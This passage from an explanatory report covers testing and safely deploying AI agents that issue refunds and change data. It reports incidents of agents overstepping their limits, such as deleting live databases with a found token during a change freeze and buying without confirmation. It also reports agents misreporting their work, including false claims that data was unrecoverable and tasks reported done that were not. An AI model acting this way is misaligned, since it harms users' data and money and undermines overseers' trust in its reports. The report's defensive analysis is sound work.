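The scores for rewording and tool faults show how much of its normal accuracy the agent kept, so 0.87 means that it lost 13%.

**Consistency.** Agents that could solve a task often did not solve it on every run. They tended to use the same kinds of actions in each run but in a different order, and their costs varied widely, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more between runs.

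This may be partly because the formula also gives a high score to consistent failure. According to Princeton's *Benchmark* page, the least accurate agent on GAIA answered 12.9% of the questions correctly but had an outcome consistency of 0.84, level with the best.

**Rewording.** GPT-4o rewrote each task five times in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and missing words. One GAIA question, about the capital of the country with the Eiffel Tower, became a fragment ending in "latest census pls". Models differed more in their sensitivity to rewording than in any other part of robustness. Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 31% of its accuracy on GAIA after rewording, but only 3% when tools failed. Most of the leading models coped well on τ-bench, where a reworded request still leads to one of a few valid tool calls, whereas on GAIA a slightly different reading can start a different web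 search.

The researchers made a fifth of tool calls fail, with timeouts, server errors, refused connections and similar problems. Most models lost little or no accuracy, and the researchers call it counterintuitive that agents handle real technical failures better than new wording. But in the published pseudocode, the software around the tool retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. Only about 10% of the faults would get past all three retries, so the agent would see an error in roughly 2% of its calls. The test is therefore weak evidence that agents handle an unreliable payment system well.

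An agent is well calibrated if it succeeds about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. Newer models were better calibrated, and Claude models did best. But to know which refunds to check, the shop also needs the agent to report higher confidence when it succeeds than when it fails. On τ-bench, most models' confidence was almost no help in telling successes from failures. Given one success and one failure, Gemini 3.1 Pro was more confident in the success 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. GPT-5.5 was more confident in the success 72% of the time.

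**Safety.** The newest models broke far fewer rules. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation on τ-bench. The researchers found that most violations were of low or moderate severity, but this depends partly on how they converted the judge's scores. Their instructions to GPT-4o, the judge, described a score of 6 to 8 out of 10 as high severity, with exposed personal data as an example, but their final analysis counted those scores as medium.

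### Is reliability just capability?

Imperfect agents need to be tested for reliability as well as accuracy, because two models with equal accuracy can fail in different ways, as agents A and B do. One objection is that a capable enough agent would automatically be reliable. An agent that always succeeds is perfectly consistent, and it would be well calibrated if it always reported full confidence. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for perfect agents but reply that no current model is close to perfect on realistic tasks, and that developers keep writing harder tasks.

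Their data support the objection more than the main finding suggests. The four accuracy figures in the table above don't fit five runs of 26 tasks, but they fit three (79.5% is 62 of 78). If there were three runs, GPT-5.2 had mixed results on six tasks and GPT-5.5 on five, so the gain in consistency came from a single task. But the same figures imply that the share of tasks solved in all three runs rose from about 48% to about 71%. A shop would probably consider that a large improvement in reliability, and accuracy rose too. Outcome consistency barely changed because it counts GPT-5.2's consistent failures the same as GPT-5.5's consistent successes.

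The GAIA results support the researchers' side better, because GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate there than their predecessors but no more reliable overall. According to Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5, its combined consistency score was 0.61 on GAIA and 0.84 on τ-bench. Testing a model on one kind of task therefore reveals little about how consistent it will be on another.

Another objection is that consistency isn't always desirable. A brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would score well but be useless, and an agent that varies its approach may find a way around an obstacle. The researchers answer that users can leave out or reweight any dimension that doesn't suit their purpose. The shop, for instance, could ignore the order of the steps but still require the same refund decision for the same facts.

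The researchers also acknowledge that they used only two benchmarks, with one harness for each, that a model judged safety, and that their choice of measures was partly subjective. They warn that using temperature 0 may overstate the reliability of agents that need some randomness to do their best work, though the study of 60,000 coding runs found that temperature 0 didn't reduce variation in outcomes.

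### When the answer key is wrong

The airline part of τ-bench originally had 50 tasks. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 because a 2025 review by Cuadron and colleagues had found errors in the other 24. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the airline tasks lists the kinds of error. Some answer keys had the wrong passenger details. Others required an action the written policy forbids, such as cancelling a flight the customer had no right to cancel. Some tasks were ambiguous, and some asked for bookings on dates that had already passed.

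These errors changed the scores substantially. Princeton's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh)* page lists an accuracy of 51.6% on the original tasks, while Princeton reports 67.7% on the 26 clean tasks. These figures imply that the model passed about a third of the faulty tasks. Where the answer key contradicted the policy, an agent could pass only by breaking a rule, so a higher score on those tasks would mean worse behaviour.

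Repeated runs don't expose faulty tasks. If the answer key wrongly requires cancelling a flight, an agent that correctly refuses will fail all five runs, which looks like a consistent weakness. The agent will also look overconfident, because it reports high confidence in an answer marked wrong. When Rabanser and colleagues removed the faulty tasks, calibration improved more than any other measure of reliability, while consistency and robustness showed no clear pattern.

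*J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of τ-bench, reports that the original benchmark, even after later revisions, still contains tasks that are impossible or have more than one correct final state. It also criticises the benchmark's method of combining scores for overestimating some models.

Coding benchmarks have a similar problem. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) describes tests that require an exact error message, even though it isn't given in the task. A model fails if it fixes the bug but words the message differently. Other tasks put essential information behind a web link that the model can't open.

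Errors can also make agents look better than they are. While checking their GAIA setup, the Princeton researchers found three leaks. A folder the agent could read contained the answers, the names of other folders revealed which benchmark it was taking, and some agents went straight to websites that host the answers. The researchers closed all three before producing the final results.

Finding such errors takes work, but models can help. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) examines tests in which a model translates a question into a database query. Its auditing agent checks each answer key by running a series of small queries, then writes a report for a human expert, who decides whether the key needs correcting. A team could begin with the tasks that every model fails in every run, because a wrong key is a likely cause.

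### Building tests for the refund agent

The shop can't rely on an airline benchmark to test its refund policy, so it needs its own tests. It would run them in a sandbox, an isolated copy of its systems with invented orders and a payment system that moves no money. The sandbox's tools should respond as the real ones do, including by returning errors. After each run, a program compares the records with the expected result and restores the starting data.

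Sandbox tests provide only limited evidence about the live system. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) argues that an agent with read-only access in a sandbox poses a different risk from the same product with access to live systems. If the agent can't issue refunds in the sandbox, testing it there can't show whether it would issue wrong refunds in the live system.

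**Simulated users.** A second model can play the customer, with instructions such as "your kettle arrived broken, but give the order number only if asked", so testers can run hundreds of conversations overnight. *On Generalization in Agentic Tool Calling* (2025) repeats the criticism that simulated users may not be as complex or unpredictable as real people. The simulator can also make mistakes, such as giving the order number for a toaster instead of the kettle, which may cause the agent to fail. Someone should therefore read a sample of the failed conversations before attributing the failures to the agent.

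**Injected faults.** Testers can make a tool fail on purpose to see how the agent responds. They might make the courier's system return a timeout, an empty record or a record without the driver's note. A particularly useful fault is a refund that goes through but returns an error, because an agent that tries again may refund the customer twice. Huo and colleagues cite research on open-source agent projects in which only 7% to 8% of tests covered areas such as security, speed or recovery from failures, and most of those tests were about security.

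**Property-based tests.** These tests check a rule that should hold in every run, whatever the agent does. A program generates many different orders and complaints, and after each run it checks rules such as these:

- The refunds on an order never add up to more than the customer paid.
- The agent never changes another customer's order.
- The agent never tells a customer about a refund that the payment system has rejected.

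Nobody has to write an answer key for each case, which partly avoids the oracle problem. But an agent that refuses every request would satisfy all three rules, so the shop still needs some cases with known answers.

A metamorphic test compares runs on related inputs instead of checking one run against a fixed answer. The decision shouldn't change if the customer's complaint is reworded, the kettle is blue, or the delivery was 12 days ago instead of 34. But if the driver's note reports an undamaged carton, the decision on day 34 should no longer be an automatic refund.

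A single difference between two runs would reveal a bug in an ordinary program, but in an agent it could be chance, so the test has to compare success rates. If the agent handles one wording of a request correctly in 18 of 20 runs and another in 11 of 20, the gap is unlikely to be chance. A gap of 18 to 16 easily could be.

**Retesting after a change.** A new model version or a new sentence in the policy can improve the average result and still break a case that used to work. Hsu and colleagues propose that every test result should specify the system it applies to, including the model version, harness, tools, access rights and the environment the agent runs in, along with an expiry date and a list of changes that would invalidate the result or require a partial retest. Their proposal is a working draft for banks, but the shop could use a simple version. It would rerun every test after switching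 models, but might rerun only the tests that involve couriers after changing the courier tool's description.

A small drop in reliability takes many runs to detect. Suppose an update lowers the success rate from 95% to 90%, which doubles the number of failures. To have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual significance level, the shop would need about 430 independent runs of each version. With 20 runs of each, it would expect about one failure before the update and two after it, and couldn't tell that difference from chance. Serious errors that code can recognise, such as a refund to the wrong customer, are easier to act on because a single case is enough to stop the update.

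The shop also can't easily tell when it has tested enough. For ordinary software, programmers can measure what share of the code their tests have run. Huo and colleagues report that no comparable measure for agents is widely accepted, and that developers use their own judgment to choose which unusual cases to include. The shop could at least count how many of its policy's rules and exemptions the tests cover, and add a test whenever monitoring of the live agent reveals an unexpected failure.

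## Running agents that can change data and spend money

Tests before release can't rule out every mistake, so the shop also has to limit the damage a live agent can do. An employee can ignore a chatbot's wrong answer, but once an agent has refunded the toaster by mistake, the shop has to recover the $80 or accept the loss.

### Incidents in 2025 and 2026

In February 2025, the Washington Post journalist Geoffrey Fowler asked Operator, an OpenAI agent that controlled a web browser, to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. The agent bought some, according to his article, republished by NZ Herald. The eggs cost $13.19, and delivery, fees and a tip brought the total to $31.43, the figure listed in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028*. Operator could pay because Fowler had logged it in to grocery sites that stored his credit cards. OpenAI said it should have asked for confirmation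 before buying anything.

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out a coding agent from Replit. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, during a declared freeze on all changes. It then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he tried and succeeded. Replit's chief executive announced better recovery tools, a mode in which the agent can only plan, and automatic separation of test databases from live ones. Separating the databases is the strongest of these protections, because an agent can't delete a database it has no connection to.

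A similar deletion in April 2026 hit PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. Its founder, Jer Crane, was using the coding agent Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6. Farrant (2026), in *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds*, reports Crane's account that the agent ran into a problem with login details during a routine task and deleted the database to fix it. The outage lasted more than 30 hours. According to ICAEW, a British accountancy body, Crane was monitoring the agent at the time but could not stop the deletion.

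Railway, the cloud company that hosted the database, published its own account. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that the agent found an access token, which works like a password, on the user's machine. The token gave access to everything in the customer's account, and the agent used it to send one delete command. Customers who deleted data through Railway's website could undo the deletion within 48 hours, but a delete command sent by a program took effect immediately.

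Crane and Railway disagree about whether the backups were deleted. Crane said they were on the same storage volume as the live data and disappeared with it, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*. Railway says the deletion only made them look unavailable, and that the company also keeps copies at another site. Crane confirmed two days after the incident that he had his data back. Railway (2026) has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions by programs.

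These cases made the news because they were unusual, so they are a poor guide to how often agents do such damage. But in all three, the agent could do more than its user intended because it had access to a stored credit card, live data or a forgotten token. An agent's permissions include every account and password it can reach, whether or not anyone meant to provide them.

### Ranking actions by the damage they can do

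The shop can rank its agent's possible actions by whether they are reversible, how many people they would affect and how much a mistake would cost. OpenAI similarly recommends rating every tool as low, medium or high risk. The ranking then determines how much freedom the agent gets.

| Action | Can the shop undo it? | Reach | Cost of a mistake | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | Nothing to undo | One customer | Low, unless the details reach the wrong person | Automatic, for this customer's orders only |
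| Add a note to an order | Yes | One order | Low | Automatic |
| Email one customer | No, it can only send a correction | One customer | May commit the shop to a promise | Automatic for routine replies |
| Refund up to $100 | Only by recovering the money | One customer | Up to $100 | Automatic, within a daily limit |
| Refund more than $100 | Only by recovering the money | One customer | The price of the item | An employee approves |
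| Email all customers | No | Every customer | High | An employee approves the final text |
| Delete the order database | Only from a backup | Every customer | Possibly the whole business | No tool and no password |

Hsu and colleagues propose a more detailed ranking for banks, with twelve classes of action. Reading data is at the bottom. Moving money is near the top because it is irreversible, and changing access permissions ranks higher still because it lets an agent expand its own powers. By this measure alone, an agent that reads data without supervision is less risky than one that drafts a bank transfer for a person to approve with one click. Reading can be much riskier when the data is sensitive, since nobody can undo a leak.

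Ranking tools one at a time can miss dangerous combinations. Suppose the shop added a tool for updating a customer's payment details. The shop can reverse a wrong update, and an $80 refund is within the limit, but an agent using both tools could send the money to a stranger.

It's also hard to rank tools that another company wrote. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 label tools by their consequences, such as spending or deleting, using only their names, descriptions and input schemas. On 100 tools it hadn't seen before, deliberately including ambiguous and high-stakes ones, the model agreed with human reviewers about the main action 90% of the time, but found the exact set of actions only 69% of the time. The system asked the user when the model was unsure, but this doesn't protect against labels the model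 is confident about and gets wrong.

### Permissions, spending limits and handover

A limit of $100 per refund still allows 200 refunds totaling $20,000. An agent could also refund a $300 coffee machine in three parts of $100. The shop therefore also needs a limit per order and a limit per day. The agent can't exceed a daily limit of $2,000, whatever the model outputs. Hsu and colleagues also recommend passwords and tokens that expire quickly and give access only to what the task requires, which would have helped PocketOS.

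Approval rules can depend on where an action takes place as well as on its type. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system in which coding agents help scientists run large computations. The agents can read logs and documentation, and edit files in the user's project folders, without approval. Any edit elsewhere in the user's home folder needs approval, because it could change the settings that control the agents' permissions. Submitting a computation always needs approval, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands.

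Code has to enforce these rules. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway, and didn't stop when she told it to. The instruction was only text in the context, so it couldn't block a deletion. For the same reason, the shop's stop button should cut off the agent's access to its tools instead of sending the model a message.

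The agent also needs a way to hand a case to an employee. OpenAI recommends doing this before high-risk actions and after repeated failures. The employee should receive the list of completed and failed tool calls along with the customer's message. An employee who sees only "refund failed" may repeat a refund that has already gone through.

### The cost of approvals

An approval step delays the customer and takes up an employee's time. If the kettle case arrives at 11 pm, the agent could issue the refund within a minute, but if an employee has to approve it, the customer may have to wait until morning.

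People also approve things they should reject. Yan tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or rejected each action. Another had a model review the actions. The third set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four types of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

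The people who were asked about every action still let through about 40% of the unrequested ones. The figure was about 46% with the model as reviewer and about 60% with rules. The rules did little to settle decisions in advance, because participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went through in this group, a person had approved 133. Rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but didn't reliably save time once Yan counted setup time.

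The participants had nothing of their own at stake, and some may have considered an extra action helpful. An employee who approves refund requests all day has more practice but also more opportunity to stop reading them. *Adoption Telemetry* (2026) cites a review in which clinicians dismissed about 90% of automatic warnings from medical software, with individual studies ranging from 49% to 96%. The paper points out that dismissing a warning is different from approving an agent's work, so the same rate may not apply.

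Whether an approval is worth its cost depends on how often the agent is wrong, how many mistakes the reviewer catches and how much each mistake costs:

```text
value of a review = error rate * share of errors caught * loss per error
```

Suppose the agent gets 0.5% of refunds wrong, a reviewer catches 60% of those mistakes, and each review takes a minute of an employee's time, which costs $0.50. Reviewing an $80 refund saves an average of $0.24, less than the review costs. Reviewing a $300 refund saves $0.90. The break-even point is a refund of about $167. If the error rate were 2%, it would be about $42, so the shop should lower its approval threshold when the agent makes more mistakes. This calculation leaves out the customer's wait and any lost goodwill. *READY or Not* (2026) applies the same idea to whole systems, using an agent's runs on representative cases to find the oversight policy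 that meets a reliability target at the lowest operating cost.

The share of errors that reviewers catch is the hardest of these numbers to measure. A careful reviewer of an agent that is right 99% of the time would approve about 99% of its requests, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless. Hsu and colleagues, who don't count reflexive approval as oversight, suggest occasionally inserting a harmless but wrong request and counting how many the reviewers catch. They also recommend tracking how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a request.

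### How a timeout can pay a customer twice

Agents often repeat a call that returned an error, which is usually harmless for a lookup but can be expensive for a payment. Suppose the payment system refunds the kettle, but its confirmation gets lost. The harness waits ten seconds, then returns a timeout error to the model.

| Step | Event | Total paid without protection | Total paid with a request key |
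|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model requests the refund and the payment system pays | $80 | $80 |
| 2 | The confirmation gets lost and the harness returns a timeout error | $80 | $80 |
| 3 | The model requests the refund again | $160 | $80 |
| 4 | The payment system confirms and the agent tells the customer about an $80 refund | $160 | $80 |

The timeout error shows only that no answer arrived in time. The context at step 3 would look the same if the payment had never happened, so even a better model couldn't tell whether to try again. Telling the agent never to retry a refund would prevent the double payment, but it would leave some customers without a refund.

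A unique request key solves the problem. Programmers usually call it an idempotency key, because an operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. The harness creates a key for this particular refund and sends it with every attempt. The payment system then works like this:

```text
refund(key, order, amount):
    if key is new:
        save key, order and amount as "in progress"
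        make the payment
        save the result under key
    else if order or amount differs from the saved values:
        return an error
    return what is saved under key
```

On the second attempt, the payment system finds the key in its records and returns the saved confirmation without paying again. It has to check for the key and save it in one indivisible step. Otherwise two simultaneous requests with the same key could both be treated as new, which is the race condition described earlier. If the system crashes halfway through a payment, the key stays marked "in progress" and someone has to check whether the money left the account, which may delay the customer's refund but prevents a second one.

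The key has to identify the customer's claim, not the tool call. In the earlier example, the first request had the identifier `call_3`. The repeated request would have a new identifier, such as `call_4`, so if the key were based on it, the payment system would treat the request as a new refund. A key such as `claim-9021-kettle` stays the same however often the model tries, even if the customer writes again the next day and a new run starts with an empty context. But if the customer bought two kettles and both arrived broken, each needs its own key, or the payment system will treat the second refund as a repeat.

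The payment system also has to keep the keys it uses to recognize repeated requests for as long as the agent might retry. If it deletes them after a day, a retry on the second day pays the refund again. A key only prevents duplicates, so the agent can still refund the wrong item once.

### Checkpoints, rollback and step limits

A checkpoint is a saved copy of data or files made while they were in good order, and rollback means returning to it. A coding agent can save a checkpoint before each set of edits, so a programmer can discard bad edits in seconds. Rolling back a shared database is harder. If a shop restored its order database to its state at noon, it would also lose every order placed that afternoon.

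The shop can't roll back a payment or an email. It can only make up for the mistake afterwards, such as by asking for the money back or sending a correction. Where possible, it can delay the irreversible step, as Railway now does with deletions. If the shop held each refund for an hour before paying it, an employee could cancel a wrong one, but customers would wait longer for their money.

Backups need to be kept where the agent can't access them. If the agent has a password that lets it delete both the live data and the only backup, it could leave nothing to restore.

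A rollback can also leave the model with a context that no longer matches the outside world. Suppose a run fails after the refund and the harness restarts it from a checkpoint saved before the refund. The restored context has no record of the payment, so the model is likely to request it again, although the customer already has the money. Here too, the request key prevents a second payment.

Step limits stop an agent that keeps repeating the same steps, and they cap the cost of a run. They are weak protection against serious damage, since the PocketOS deletion took a single command. A limit of 20 rounds can also allow more than 20 actions, because one response can contain several tool calls. Another problem is that a limit can stop a run halfway through a job. If the agent cancels an order to replace it and then reaches the limit, the customer is left with no order. The harness therefore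 has to pass an unfinished case to an employee with a list of what the agent has already changed.

### What to log, and why a log may not reproduce a run

To investigate a wrong refund, the shop needs a record of every step of the run.

| What to record | In the kettle case |
|---|---|
| Context | The exact policy, messages and earlier results that the model received |
| Call | `issue_refund`, order 4417, $80, and the request key |
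| Result | Timeout after ten seconds |
| Versions | Model, settings, harness, tool descriptions and policy |
| Approval | Who approved the refund, when, and what they saw |

Huo and colleagues recommend recording this before release and keeping it at least until the rollout is complete. Hsu and colleagues recommend also recording the name of the person accountable for the agent. The log should be stored where the agent can't edit it. It contains customers' personal details, so the shop has to limit who can read it.

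Even a complete log can be hard to interpret when a run fails. A long run can exceed 100,000 tokens, most of them irrelevant to the failure. According to Huo and colleagues, a wrong decision at step 7 may not become visible until step 50, and even the best models are only modestly accurate at finding the step that went wrong.

The log may also not be enough to reproduce the failure, because repeated runs differ for the reasons given earlier. Some of those causes, such as how busy the provider's server was, never appear in the log.

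A developer can still use the log in two ways. The first is to play back the recorded outputs and results. This shows exactly what happened, but not whether the model would make the same choice again, because the model doesn't run. The second is to give the model the recorded context many times in a sandbox. If it requests a refund for the toaster in 3 of 100 attempts, it probably makes this mistake only occasionally. If it does so in 90, something in the context is probably misleading it.

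### When an agent's report differs from the record

Agents' own accounts of their work are less reliable than logs. In the incidents described earlier, Operator reported a total of $19.68 for the $31.43 grocery order, and Replit's agent was wrong about whether Lemkin could recover his data. After the PocketOS deletion, Cursor wrote what Crane called a confession, listing the safety rules it had broken. Like a model's written reasoning, this kind of explanation may be accurate, but it isn't a record of what caused the action.

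A report can also mislead by leaving something out. For instance, the shop's agent might fail to open the courier's record, issue the refund anyway and report "Refund complete". The payment records would confirm the refund, but only the log would show that the agent never saw evidence of damage. A useful check therefore covers failed calls as well as the final result.

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) found similar gaps between reports and reality in a two-week experiment. They set up six agents, four running on the Kimi K2.5 model and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual computer, email account and lasting memory, as well as access to a group chat. The agents could run any command, use their tools without restrictions and edit their own instructions. Twenty AI researchers used the agents normally or tried to make them misbehave.

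The paper describes eleven cases where things went wrong. Agents obeyed people who had no authority over them, disclosed private information, damaged their own systems and used up computing resources in endless loops. Several reported finishing tasks they hadn't finished. One agent tried to protect a secret in an email. It had no tool for deleting messages, so it disabled its entire email program, but the secret remained accessible.

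The study was exploratory and its participants were looking for failures, so it shows that these failures can happen but not how often. Many shops would also give their agents far less access. Some attacks failed, including attempts to get an agent to send emails under a false identity. The agents also acted less independently than their setup allowed. They rarely used the scheduling tools to continue work by themselves, and usually asked their owners for detailed instructions.

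### Who is responsible

A system can create legal liability even without tools. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the case mentioned earlier, the chatbot had only given a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument, held the airline responsible for all the information on its website, and awarded the customer about C$812, including interest and fees.

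The tribunal handles small claims and its decisions don't bind other courts, but its reasoning would still be a problem for any company that tried to blame its software. If the shop's chatbot wrongly promised a refund, the shop might have to pay it. Rabanser and colleagues mention another chatbot, run by the New York City government, that gave businesses illegal advice.

The law is less settled when an agent acts against someone who never dealt with its owner. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was investigating how its agents had broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and at four other services. Fortune (2026) reported that it was unclear whether the law would treat the agents as an extension of OpenAI or as separate entities. A shop whose agent handles an ordinary refund should expect to be held responsible for the result, because the shop chose the tools, set the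 limits and holds the customer's money.

### How organisations run agents in practice

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues surveyed 306 people who build agents and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025 for *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025). The main results cover 86 systems in regular use or a pilot phase, though not every respondent answered every question.

| Finding | Share of systems |
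|---|---|
| Run at most ten steps before a person intervenes | 68% |
| Rely mainly on people to evaluate the results | 74% |
| Serve people instead of other software | 92.5% |
| Mainly serve the organisation's own employees | 52% |
| Can take minutes or longer to respond | 66% |

According to The Decoder, a news site that covered the study, 47% of the agents ran fewer than five steps before a person intervened. The four-step kettle refund is fairly typical by this measure. The interviewed teams said they often release an agent to their own employees first, because mistakes there do less harm and someone is available to catch them. They accepted less capable systems in return for more control.

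The sample leans towards the researchers' professional networks and towards companies willing to discuss their systems. Models have also improved a great deal since November 2025, so the limits on steps may have loosened.

Later evidence is patchy. *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (2026) studied eleven teams in one software organisation. Of 33 people who answered a question about their agents' abilities, 32 said the agents could take at least one kind of action, such as editing files or running commands. Another version of the questionnaire asked ten people about human control. Three said their agents needed approval to act, one said theirs acted unsupervised, two said theirs couldn't act, and four weren't sure. These samples are too small to generalise from. Still, a team can't rely on approval to catch mistakes if it doesn't know whether its agent needs approval.

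Individual companies report much larger operations. Hsu and colleagues cite the payments company Stripe, which merges more than 1,300 agent-written code changes a week, each after human review. *Adoption Telemetry* reports that suppliers of customer-service agents claim their products resolve between 40% and 85% of cases without a person. It treats these figures as marketing because the companies define "resolved" differently. If a supplier counts a case as resolved whenever the customer stops writing, its figure would include customers who gave up on a refund.
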